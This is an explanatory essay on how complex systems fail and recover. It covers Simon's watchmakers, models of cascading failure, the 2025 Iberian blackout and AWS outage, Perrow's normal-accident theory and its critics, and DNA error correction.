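Builders may also struggle because they have no stable version to return to when something goes wrong. In 1962, the economist Herbert Simon illustrated the value of such versions with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who both make watches with 1,000 parts. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, which falls to pieces if a customer interrupts him. Hora makes units of ten parts that hold together, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. If a customer interrupts him, Hora loses only the unit he is working on.

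Simon assumed a 1 in 100 chance of interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus then finishes a watch on about 43 of every million attempts, since 0.99^1,000 is about 0.000043. Hora must complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small units, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but he succeeds on about 90 per cent of his attempts at each assembly.

Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. An exact calculation gives about half that. The average number of steps needed to finish an assembly of *k* pieces is

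(0.99^(−*k*) − 1) / 0.01

This comes to about 2.3 million steps for Tempus's watch. For Hora it is 10.6 steps per assembly, or about 1,170 for the whole watch. At one step a minute, Tempus would need more than four years of non-stop work and Hora about 20 hours.

The mathematics proves that stable units save time under these assumptions. If interruptions came only once in 100,000 steps, Tempus would be slightly faster, with 1,005 steps to Hora's 1,110, because Hora has extra joining to do. The calculation also covers only how long a watch takes to assemble, not whether it works when finished, and Hora's ten-part units are stable even though none of them can tell the time.

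John Gall, a paediatrician who wrote about why systems fail, made a much stronger claim in the 1970s. He held that every complex system that works grew from a simple system that worked, and that a complex system designed from scratch never works. Simon's calculation does not prove this rule of thumb, but there is a good reason to follow it. If builders add to a working system one piece at a time and it stops working, the latest addition probably caused the failure, and they can remove it.

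Viking 1 is a possible counterexample, since NASA landed it on Mars in 1976 without first landing anything simpler there. *Irretrievability* recounts that the lander worked on the surface for six years, until a software update accidentally overwrote the code that pointed its antenna.

Gall's rule excludes very little if earlier spacecraft of other kinds count as the simple system that worked, as someone defending the rule might argue for Viking 1. Almost every machine has a predecessor in that loose sense. The Ariane 5 had a much closer predecessor than Viking 1 did, and it failed on its first flight because of software its engineers had kept from that predecessor.

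## How does one fault bring down a whole system?

One fault can bring down a whole system through a cascade, in which each failure makes further failures more likely. Widespread failures can also come from a common cause, without a cascade. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, but the computers did not bring one another down.

Models of cascades differ mainly in how one failure leads to the next. The simplest model leaves out this mechanism and tracks only how many further failures each failure causes.

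### Counting the failures that follow

In a branching process, each failure causes an average of λ others, each of those causes an average of λ more, and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total from one initial failure is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

This comes to 2 failures when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If λ is above 1, the cascade may continue until every part has failed.

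When λ is close to 1, the average size of a cascade is a poor guide to a typical one. Suppose the number of failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for rare, independent events. With λ at 0.99, about half of all cascades end after one or two failures, but the average is still 100 because about 1 in 60 reaches 1,000 or more. With λ at 0.9, only about 1 in 100,000 reaches that size. Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the average cascade ten times as large and cascades of at least 1,000 failures more than a thousand times as likely.

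When λ is exactly 1, cascades at least 100 times as large are only about 10 times as rare, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. A run of small cascades is therefore weak evidence that the next will be small. At λ = 0.99, an operator who sees 50 cascades has a 43 per cent chance of seeing none reach 1,000 failures.

Researchers can't learn much by counting large blackouts, which are rare, but they can estimate λ from small cascades, which are common. Suppose a utility's records contain 100 initial line outages, followed by 30 more, then 10, then 4. Of the 144 outages, 44 followed from an earlier one, so λ is about 44/144, or 0.31. The electrical engineer Ian Dobson has fitted branching processes to utility records. He and his colleagues argue in *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) that when data or computing power is limited,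 an approximate model is better than ignoring cascades.

According to *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014), λ is below 1 for blackouts, so the outages always die out. But the model leaves out the grid's layout, the flow of power and the operators' response. λ may rise as lines drop out of a strained grid, so an average from ordinary days could badly underestimate the risk when the grid is strained.

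### When the survivors take on more load

In many networks, one failure causes another because the remaining parts have to take over the failed part's load. If three identical power lines share a load equally and one fails, each of the other two must carry 50 per cent more. If neither has that much spare capacity, both overload and shut down too.

In 2002, Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, modelled this for networks of any shape. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them, and a node's load is the number of these paths that pass through it. A node's capacity is

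*C* = (1 + α) × *L*

where *L* is its load when the whole network is working and α is its margin of spare capacity. When a node fails, traffic moves to the shortest paths that remain. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails as well, and the process repeats until the surviving nodes can all carry their loads.

An invented network has 13 nodes. Five are in the west (a hub with four stations attached) and five are in the east, with the same layout. One relay joins the two hubs directly, and a longer route between them runs through two other relays. All 25 paths between west and east take the direct route. The direct relay has a load of 37 and each relay on the longer route has a load of 17, counting paths that start or end at a node as well as those that pass through it.

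If the direct relay fails, the 25 paths move to the longer route and the load on each of its relays rises to 41. Both relays would fail even with a capacity of 34, twice what they normally need, and the network would split in two. The backup route fails because the model gives little capacity to nodes that normally carry little traffic.

Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had far more links than the rest. With 20 per cent spare capacity, removing the node with the highest load disconnected more than 3,000 others. Removing a random node usually did little damage. Cascades did not occur in networks where every node had three links, even with only 5 per cent spare capacity. On a map of the western US power grid, removing one heavily loaded node cut the largest connected part to less than half its size, even when every node had twice the capacity it normally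 needed.

That last result is weak evidence about the actual grid, because electricity spreads over every available path rather than taking only the shortest. How much flows along each path depends on the impedance of the lines (their opposition to alternating current). In the invented network, some power would therefore already be flowing along the longer route before the relay failed. The model also leaves out voltage, so it cannot represent a failure in which voltage goes out of range while every line has spare capacity.

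Researchers have made the models more realistic in stages. *Cascading failures in spatially-embedded random networks* (2013) keeps Motter and Lai's rule for capacity but spreads the flow across the network. More detailed blackout simulations include power flow and the operators' response, but they need far more data about a particular grid.

*Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) used a version of the simple model in which links fail instead of nodes, and found overloads far from the first failure. Operators who watch only the neighbours of a broken line might therefore miss the next overload.

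### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations rely on computers that themselves need power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this with two networks in which every node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it remains connected to the main body of its own network.

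Suppose a storm destroys some of the power stations. Their partner computers fail, which cuts other computers off from the main computer network. Those computers then fail, and so do their partner power stations, which breaks up the power network further. The damage passes back and forth between the two networks until it stops spreading or nothing is left.

When two interdependent networks each have randomly placed links, with an average of *k* links per node, both collapse once the share of nodes that survive the initial damage falls below 2.4554/*k*. For a single network of the same kind, the threshold is 1/*k*. With an average of four links per node, a single network collapses after losing 75 per cent of its nodes, but two interdependent networks collapse after losing about 39 per cent.

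The collapse is also abrupt. In a single network, the working part shrinks gradually to nothing as more nodes are destroyed. In the interdependent pair with four links per node, destroying 38 per cent of the nodes leaves about 37 per cent of the original network working, and destroying 39 per cent leaves none. *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks* (2012) describes a long plateau near this threshold, where an observer could see many stages of small losses before the sudden collapse.

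Buldyrev and colleagues found that hubs, which make a single network more robust to random damage, make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile, because a hub in one network can depend on a poorly connected node in the other that is easy to cut off.

The model's assumptions are harsh, however. Some real computers have backup batteries, and a town with its own generator can keep its lights on after losing its connection to the national grid. In *Cascading failures in interdependent networks with finite functional components*, Di Muro, Buldyrev and colleagues (2016) modelled networks in which small disconnected groups can keep working. The collapse was still abrupt if a group needed at least three nodes to function, but gradual if two were enough. In networks laid out on a grid, it was abrupt only if nodes could depend on partners far enough away. The model is good evidence that mutual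 dependence can produce sudden collapse, but the 39 per cent threshold is not an estimate for any real power system.

### Failures that outlast their trigger

Computer services can stay down after the original problem is gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) calls this a metastable failure. A temporary trigger overloads the system, and the overload creates enough extra work to keep it overloaded.

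Retries are the most common source of the extra work. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and receives 60. If a request gets no answer in time, the customer's software tries again, up to twice. Normally almost every request succeeds on the first attempt. Then a network fault interrupts the service for a minute and a queue builds up. When the network returns, the queue is so long that each request expires before the server reaches it. Every request is now attempted three times, so the server receives 180 requests a second. The service stays down even though the network is working again, because the server spends its time answering requests that customers have already abandoned.

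If the server had been receiving 30 new requests a second, three attempts at each would have produced only 90 a second, and the queue would have cleared. This server is therefore stable below about 33 new requests a second. Between 33 and 100 it is vulnerable, meaning it works well until something disturbs it badly enough.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that appeared to fit this pattern, plus one at Twitter. The failures included at least 4 of 15 major outages over a decade at Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing company. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Where reports gave a duration, outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted more than three days. The reports were often vague, so the researchers had to use judgement. A search of severe public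 incidents also cannot show how common the pattern is among all failures.

In a review of Bronson and colleagues' paper, Brooker (2021) welcomed the attention to the problem but thought they had overstated its novelty, since control engineers and operations researchers already knew about similar effects.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power because voltage rose too high, which had never before caused a blackout on the European grid. An alternating-current grid carries active power, which runs appliances, and reactive power, which moves back and forth without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, and too much of it raises the voltage, so generators and other equipment have to absorb the excess.

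Spain's grid was short of equipment that could do this quickly. EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, reported that most Spanish renewable generators ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed depended on their output rather than the voltage. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, adds that some conventional generators absorbed less than the rules required. Operators had to switch shunt reactors, which also absorb reactive power, by hand. Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, which left little margin before generators disconnected to prevent damage.

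The sequence, according to ENTSO-E and to Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, was as follows:

- Between 12:00 and 12:32, power and voltage began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators connected more lines and reduced the flow between Spain and France. This damped the swings but raised the voltage, which was still within limits.
- At 12:32:57, a transformer in Granada disconnected, removing 355 megawatts of generation. The voltage on its grid side was only 417.9 kilovolts, but its overvoltage protection had activated.
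- At 12:33:16, solar plants in Badajoz disconnected, removing another 727 megawatts.
- A second later, wind and solar plants in five provinces began to disconnect, removing 928 megawatts. With smaller losses, Spain had now lost about 2.5 gigawatts.
- At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic systems cut off some consumers but could not stop the collapse.
- At 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected. Only 24 seconds had passed since the transformer in Granada.

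Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power. Its loss also lightened the load on some lines, which then produced more reactive power. Both effects raised the voltage, which disconnected more plants. Only about 58 per cent of the shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, partly because operators had switched some reactors off when the swings lowered the voltage and had no time to switch them back on.

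ENTSO-E found no single root cause. The contributing factors included poor voltage control and many protection settings that did not meet the requirements or suit the needs of the grid. Some details are uncertain because investigators struggled to get good data from several Spanish companies.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how an outage spread through the company's Northern Virginia region. The outage began with a fault in software that maintained internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on.

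One program wrote plans listing the addresses to use for DynamoDB. AWS ran three independent copies of a second program to apply these plans, so that the system could survive the loss of one copy. On 19 October, one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, another copy applied a much newer plan. The slow copy then overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The faster copy deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up, which left DynamoDB with no addresses.

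New connections to DynamoDB began failing at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and the automatic system could not repair the address record. Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the wider outage lasted until 2:20 p.m.

Part of the delay came from EC2, which rents virtual servers to customers. Its management software holds a temporary lease on each physical server and uses DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. While DynamoDB was down, leases expired. Virtual servers already in use kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on physical servers without a lease.

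When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew so many leases that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout queued another attempt. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. At 4:14 a.m., engineers began limiting new work and restarting parts of the software to clear its queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

EC2 could now start servers, but a backlog of network settings left some of the new ones without a working connection. Automatic health checks on AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, therefore failed even when the equipment was sound. The checks repeatedly removed and restored healthy capacity, which overloaded the checking system. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the automatic removal and returned the healthy capacity to service.

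No one model covers either event from beginning to end:

| Link in the chain | Closest model | What the model leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish generators disconnect, and others follow | Branching process | The rising voltage that connected them |
| Lighter load on Spanish lines raises the voltage | None of the four | Load redistribution predicts trouble from too much load, not too little |
| AWS services fail because DynamoDB is unreachable | Interdependent networks | Most of the dependence ran one way |
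| EC2 leases keep timing out after DynamoDB returns | Metastable failure | Nothing important |
| Removing load balancers leaves too little capacity for some customers | Load redistribution | The health checks that removed sound equipment |

### Stopping a cascade

Slack, or spare capacity, can stop a cascade before it starts, but it costs money all the time and helps only occasionally. If three lines share a load equally, each must be able to carry 50 per cent more than its normal load for the system to survive the loss of one. With eleven lines, each needs only 10 per cent more. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache (a store of recent answers) that handles 90 per cent of requests lets the service accept 3,000 a second. Limiting the service to 300 would keep it safe if the cache failed, but it would turn away nine-tenths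 of the requests it could otherwise serve. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) uses queueing models and simulations to predict when a service becomes vulnerable, so that engineers can decide how much slack they need.

The slack also has to be of the right kind. Spain's grid needed spare capacity to absorb reactive power within seconds. Its lines had plenty of room for more power, but their light loading was part of the problem.

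Isolation limits how far a cascade can spread. When the lines to France and Morocco disconnected, the rest of Europe was almost unaffected, but Spain and Portugal lost their neighbours' support. AWS customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, but they had to maintain them in normal times too.

Cutting off a part to protect it can also make a cascade worse. Spanish generators disconnected to avoid damage from high voltage, and this pushed the voltage higher. AWS plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can lose when health checks fail. The drawback is that some faulty equipment may stay in service longer.

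Shedding load means refusing some customers so that the system can serve the others. Operators used it in more than 55 per cent of the metastable failures that Huang and colleagues studied. In the example with retries, they would have to turn away almost half of the new requests until the queue cleared. AWS's limits helped EC2 recover, but customers were still refused after the servers had regained their leases. In Spain and Portugal, shedding load failed because the voltage was too high, and cutting off consumers tends to raise it further by reducing the load on the lines.

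Limiting retries takes little effort, but it makes a service less reliable on ordinary days. If 1 request in 100 fails at random, allowing two retries reduces the failures that customers see from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. A compromise is to cap retries at, say, 10 per cent of new requests. The server that receives 60 new requests a second would then get at most 66 attempts a second, well within its capacity of 100, and there would still be enough retries to cover the occasional random failure. During a widespread fault, though, most failed requests would not be retried.

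## Are accidents in complex systems inevitable?

In 1984, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to run them safely. He was right that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. But his theory does not predict how often such accidents will happen, and engineers can often change the two properties he thought made them inevitable.

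### Perrow's argument

The two properties in Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, expanded 1999) are interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means there is so little slack that a disturbance in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene.

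Parts can interact just because they are close together, even if nobody designed a connection between them, as an oil tank and the engine did on the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*. The ship scraped a sunken wreck on the Mississippi, which cut its hull exactly where the oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room and then past a shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

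Perrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nothing people build is perfect, so any part of a system can fail, including its design, its procedures and its operators.
2. In an interactively complex system, small failures will occasionally combine in a way that defeats the safeguards and baffles the operators.
3. Only people close to the trouble can work out what is happening, so they need the freedom to use their own judgement.
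4. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads too fast for this. People must respond immediately and in a prescribed way, under the control of managers who can see the whole system.
5. No organisation can fully provide both local discretion and central control.
6. A system with both properties will therefore have an accident sooner or later.

Perrow calls this a system accident, or a normal accident. Extra safety devices don't reliably prevent such accidents because they add parts that can interact.

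Perrow states the fifth step more cautiously in *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopedia entry, where he calls combining the two "difficult, and perhaps impossible". The argument can still hold, since an organisation that combines them badly will fail to prevent some accidents. But how many it fails to prevent then depends on how well it can combine them, which is an empirical question.

### Three Mile Island

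Perrow developed the theory from an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. Kemeny, who chaired the presidential commission on the accident, described how it started as an "extremely small and unimportant malfunction" in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (1979).

The pumps supplying water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked their water. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve correctly opened to release it but then stuck open. A light in the control room seemed to indicate that the valve had shut, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to shut.

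Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours. Pockets of steam made the reactor appear to have plenty of water, so the operators followed their training and cut back the emergency supply. More than half of the core melted. According to *Accidents, Normal*, the whole core could have melted and released large amounts of radioactivity if someone who arrived about two hours in had not realised what was wrong.

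Perrow counts four failures: the loss of the normal water supply, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. He thinks the operators could easily have handled any one alone. This supports his claim that combinations of failures can baffle people, but it is weaker evidence that the accident was inevitable. Three of the four failures had happened before, so the industry could already have learned from them.

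The plant also had some unplanned slack. *Normal Accidents* describes how the operators kept coolant moving with two pumps that were not designed to cool the core. One soon failed, but the other ran for days.

### The chart

Perrow sorted systems by both properties. The table gives some of his examples.

| | Mostly linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams | Nuclear plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning |
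| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, mining (only slightly complex) |

Linear interactions are ones people expect or can easily see. If part of a dam breaks, engineers can understand what is happening but may be unable to stop it, so dams suit central control and rehearsed responses. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it can find another teacher or delay a decision, so local discretion does little harm. An assembly line can work with either central control or local discretion. Only systems that are both complex and tightly coupled need both at the same time.

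Perrow concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign such systems if an accident could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas.

### The reply from aircraft carriers

Other researchers looked for organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts studied flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck. They expected sailors to follow formal orders through a steep hierarchy, and were surprised by how flexibly the sailors worked. The work was so complex that no one person knew every task needed to fly the aircraft safely.

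Even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing. At least three people controlled the setting of the arresting gear, which stops an aircraft as it lands, and a senior officer oversaw them. La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini also studied air traffic control. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick and his colleagues later listed five habits of such "high-reliability organisations":

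- preoccupation with failure
- reluctance to simplify
- attention to operations
- commitment to resilience
- deference to expertise

The last habit challenges Perrow's fifth step. If an organisation follows its hierarchy on ordinary days but lets the people who know most decide in an emergency, it may get much of the benefit of both arrangements.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that sailors had this freedom only to abort a landing, which was almost always safe because there was little other traffic. At a busy airport, a pilot who aborts a landing may fly towards another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Local discretion works well when one action is safe whatever the rest of the system is doing, but many systems have no such action.

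Air traffic control is also a doubtful counterexample to Perrow. It divides the sky into sectors, limits handovers between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. As Leveson and colleagues argue, it is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. Perrow likewise thought that separation rules had loosened its coupling. The safety record of air traffic control is therefore good evidence that engineers can reduce the danger by loosening the coupling, but not that good habits can make a tightly coupled system safe.

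The researchers also chose organisations because they had good records. They did not study organisations with bad records, so they could not tell whether the habits they saw were unusual or had prevented accidents. The carriers were on peacetime exercises and could postpone flights in bad weather, which a crew at war or a company with a deadline might not be able to do. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that flight operations are only one part of a carrier and may not represent the whole ship.

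Good habits can also disappear quickly. In 2001, the submarine USS Greeneville hit a Japanese ship while surfacing. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (2003) reported that crew members had not questioned their commander, although their jobs required them to, and that the submarine's culture of reliability had broken down within hours.

### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The military had strong reasons to prevent an accident, so this record should have favoured the optimists. According to *Accidents, Normal*, however, Sagan found ineffective training, accidents from which people often learnt nothing, and groups that put their own interests ahead of safety. He concluded that Perrow's theory better explained the accidents and near misses. Perrow wrote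 *Accidents, Normal* himself, so he had an interest in the result.

*Normal Accidents* describes one such near miss, from June 1980. Equipment that sent warnings to American command posts also sent constant test messages in the same format, which reported zero missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers recognised a false alarm because satellites and radar had detected no missiles. They left the equipment unchanged to see whether the problem would recur, and it did three days later.

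Near misses like this one support either theory because, as Leveson and colleagues observe, they may show how lucky we have been or how well the defences work. The long record without an accidental nuclear detonation does not settle the matter either. After 60 years without one, the 95 per cent upper bound on the annual risk is about 5 per cent (3/60), assuming constant risk and independent years, but the true risk could be far lower.

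In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) credits the safety record of nuclear weapons mostly to conservative engineering. Designers relied on simple mechanical devices to prevent accidental detonation and kept software out of them. If she is right, the record is weaker evidence about military culture than either side of the debate assumed.

### Can anyone measure complexity and coupling?

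Testing Perrow's theory requires classifying systems before looking at their accidents. Leveson and colleagues object that his definitions are too vague for this and that he treats all the systems in an industry alike, although their designs differ. They quote a footnote in which Perrow admits that he may have partly inferred complexity and coupling from how often accidents happened. If so, systems with frequent accidents would tend to land in the complex, tightly coupled corner of his chart whether or not the theory is right.

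Leveson and colleagues also argue that Perrow's chart predicts badly. Airliners are in the dangerous corner but seldom crash, while mining is outside it and has historically been very dangerous. Perrow can answer the point about mining, because he separates system accidents from component failures, whose consequences people could have anticipated, and he thinks most mining accidents are component failures. They also cite the high accident rates of chemical plants, which they class as manufacturing, but Perrow lists chemical plants among his complex, tightly coupled systems, so these accidents, if anything, support his theory.

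This defence makes the theory harder to test, though, since people may disagree about what somebody could have anticipated. It also excludes many famous disasters. *Accidents, Normal* says that Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not true system accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes. *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), also by Perrow, says the same of Fukushima. These disasters are therefore poor evidence that careful management cannot prevent accidents in dangerous systems.

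Perrow cites work by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry, and says it supports his theory.

### Accidents as a loss of control

Leveson thinks both sides wrongly assume that accidents begin with something breaking. Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced a brief false signal, which engineers had expected. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft fell to the surface. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the design of the whole system was at fault because nobody had accounted for how the two would interact.

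In Leveson's approach, called STAMP, safety means keeping a system within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. People, programs, managers or regulators can act as controllers that enforce these limits. Each controller needs an accurate picture of the system and feedback to keep it accurate. At Three Mile Island, the operators thought an open valve was closed because a light wrongly indicated that it was. An analyst using STAMP would ask why the designers had not given the operators a better indicator, and who should have checked.

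This approach favors removing a hazard over adding backups, because removal is often cheaper and more effective. *System safety* (2018) gives the example of storing radioactive solutions in containers that cannot come close enough to each other to start a chain reaction. Backups that share a design fault gave the Ariane 5 no protection, and backups can also encourage people to take risks. Leveson and colleagues say that NASA launched Challenger in cold weather partly because managers trusted a backup seal, which failed after the main one did.

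Leveson's approach makes Perrow's conclusion less pessimistic, since it treats risk as depending on the particular design rather than the industry. But designers can only add controls for interactions they think of, and anyone can attribute an accident to inadequate control afterwards. Leveson and colleagues say they have applied STAMP to the Space Shuttle programme, missile defence and outpatient surgery. These applications show that people can use STAMP, but they don't establish that it prevents accidents.

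### Learning from other people's failures

If people learn from each failure, the risk should fall over time. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board helps aviation do this by investigating crashes. It does not regulate airlines, so it has less reason to protect the regulator. This independence matters because, as *Accidents, Normal* points out, investigators often blame operators first, which avoids an expensive redesign.

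The other institution collects reports of mistakes that did not lead to a crash. In 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misinterpreted a confusing map and reports from air traffic control. United Airlines had already warned its own pilots about the hazard through an internal reporting scheme, but TWA had none. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, had tried to run a national scheme in the late 1960s, but pilots and controllers did not support it.

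After the crash, the regulator let NASA supervise a new scheme, and NASA hired a research institute to run it. People who reported their mistakes received immunity except in extreme cases, and the scheme removed their names before making the reports public. According to *Normal Accidents*, the scheme received more than 4,000 reports a year.

Civil aviation's accident rate has fallen, but it is hard to say how much these institutions contributed. Airlines were also replacing piston engines with jets, which Perrow considers less complex, and installing devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Because the institutions and the new equipment reached many airlines over the same decades, the falling rate doesn't show how much each contributed. The number of reports is no better a measure, because it could rise if flying became more dangerous or if pilots trusted the reporting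 scheme more.

The nuclear industry had less of this before Three Mile Island, and Perrow thought a similar reporting scheme would help it. After the accident, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspection teams include staff from other plants. It is even harder to tell whether these inspections reduced major accidents, because such accidents were already so rare that a change in their number would be weak evidence.

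Organizations can also forget lessons. An engineer whose chemical plant had suffered a catastrophic failure feared that staff would leave and "time will erode the memory". When technology changes, experience with an old design may not apply to a new one. Leveson gives the reduced ability to learn from experience as one reason for wanting a new approach to safety.

### What "inevitable" means

PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary on a US patient safety website, attributes to Perrow the theory that a major accident becomes more probable over time, whatever people do to prevent it. The chance of at least one major accident does grow the longer a system runs unchanged, but the chance in any given year need not rise. Perrow wrote that "normal" was "not a statement of frequency".

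If a system has the same risk of an accident every year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one accident approaches certainty over time, however small the risk is. With a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance is 63 per cent over a century and more than 99 per cent over 500 years. With a risk of one in a million a year, an accident is still eventually certain, but the chance over a century is only about 1 in 10,000. We therefore can't decide whether to build a system just from knowing that an accident is inevitable in this sense.

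An accident also stops being inevitable if the annual risk falls fast enough. If it starts at 1 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its current value every year, the risks for all future years add up to 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, and the chance of ever having an accident is about 18 per cent. Perrow's account allows for such improvement, since he thought almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled had become simpler or more loosely coupled.

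The more systems there are, the more likely it is that one of them will have an accident. If 400 nuclear plants each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major accident every year, there would be one about every 25 years on average. In 1984, Perrow expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade. As he noted in *Getting to Catastrophe*, there were two in the next three decades, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Neither was a normal accident by his own definition, so they support his warning about nuclear power more than his explanation of why such accidents happen.

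Most serious accidents also stop short of a catastrophe. After the Bhopal gas leak killed thousands of people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because other conditions for a catastrophe, such as the wrong wind or a crowd nearby, were absent. Perrow's case for abandoning some technologies therefore depends on how often accidents happen and how much harm they do, as well as on whether they can be ruled out.

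## How do living things recover from errors?

Living things make errors constantly and survive mainly by checking their work and discarding what they cannot repair. A human cell makes more than 100,000 mistakes each time it copies its DNA, and leaves at most about a dozen uncorrected. But discarding works only where there are spares, which limits how far engineers can use the same method.

### One mistake in copying DNA

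DNA has two strands, each a chain of chemical units called bases. The four kinds of base pair up, A with T and G with C, so each strand contains the information needed to rebuild the other. Before a cell divides, the strands separate and an enzyme called DNA polymerase builds a new partner for each, one base at a time.

Suppose the polymerase puts a G opposite a T. In engineers' terms this is an error but not yet a failure. It is already unusual, because the polymerase selects bases that fit and gets only about 1 in 100,000 wrong. As BioNumbers, a Harvard database, explains, two more stages follow in most organisms. In proofreading, an enzyme that works with the polymerase cuts off the wrong base before copying continues, which removes about 99 in 100 mistakes. If the G escapes, other proteins carry out mismatch repair. They cut out the stretch of new strand that contains it, and the cell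 fills the gap. This removes about 99 in 100 of the mistakes that remain. The chance that any one base ends up wrong is then

1/100,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

A human cell has to copy 12.8 billion bases. Base selection alone would leave about 128,000 mistakes, and proofreading cuts these to about 1,280. *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading* credits human mismatch repair with a further 1,000-fold improvement, which leaves about one mistake, whereas a 100-fold improvement would leave about 13.

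These figures are averages over different types of mistake. *Base Selection, Proofreading, and Mismatch Repair During DNA-Replication in Escherichia-coli* estimated each stage's contribution by comparing strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that lacked one or more of the stages. Proofreading reduced errors 40- to 200-fold and mismatch repair 20- to 400-fold, depending on the type of mistake.

Mismatch repair also has to determine which strand is wrong. DNA has only two strands, so a cell can't go by the majority, as engineers do with three or more redundant computers. In *E. coli*, the old strand carries chemical tags that the new one lacks, and the repair proteins cut the untagged strand. Within minutes, another enzyme tags the new strand too, and the repair proteins can no longer cut it.

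In *Real-time monitoring of replication errors' fate reveals the origin and dynamics*, Enrico Bena, Ollion and colleagues (2024) showed that this deadline matters. They followed more than 20,000 mistakes in living *E. coli* by attaching a fluorescent label to a repair protein, which formed a bright spot wherever it gathered at a mistake. Most spots vanished in about 40 seconds, when the cell fixed the mistake. About 1 per cent lasted until the next round of copying made the mistake permanent, so the repair proteins had found many of these mistakes but not fixed them in time. When the researchers gave cells an extra copy of the gene for the tagging enzyme, more repairs failed.

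Multiplying the stages' contributions together wrongly assumes that losing one stage leaves the others unaffected. *Extended sequence context shapes mutational bias in Escherichia coli* (Jago, Green and colleagues, 2026) pooled data from 32 experiments. Strains without mismatch repair mutated about 120 times as fast as normal, and strains without proofreading about 4,000 times as fast. Disabling mismatch repair in a strain that already lacks proofreading raises the rate by a factor of only 1.5, to about 6,000 times normal.

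Proofreading itself therefore contributes a factor of about 50 (6,000/120). The rest of the 4,000-fold increase probably occurs because losing proofreading creates more mismatches than mismatch repair can handle, much as losing one power line can overload its neighbours.

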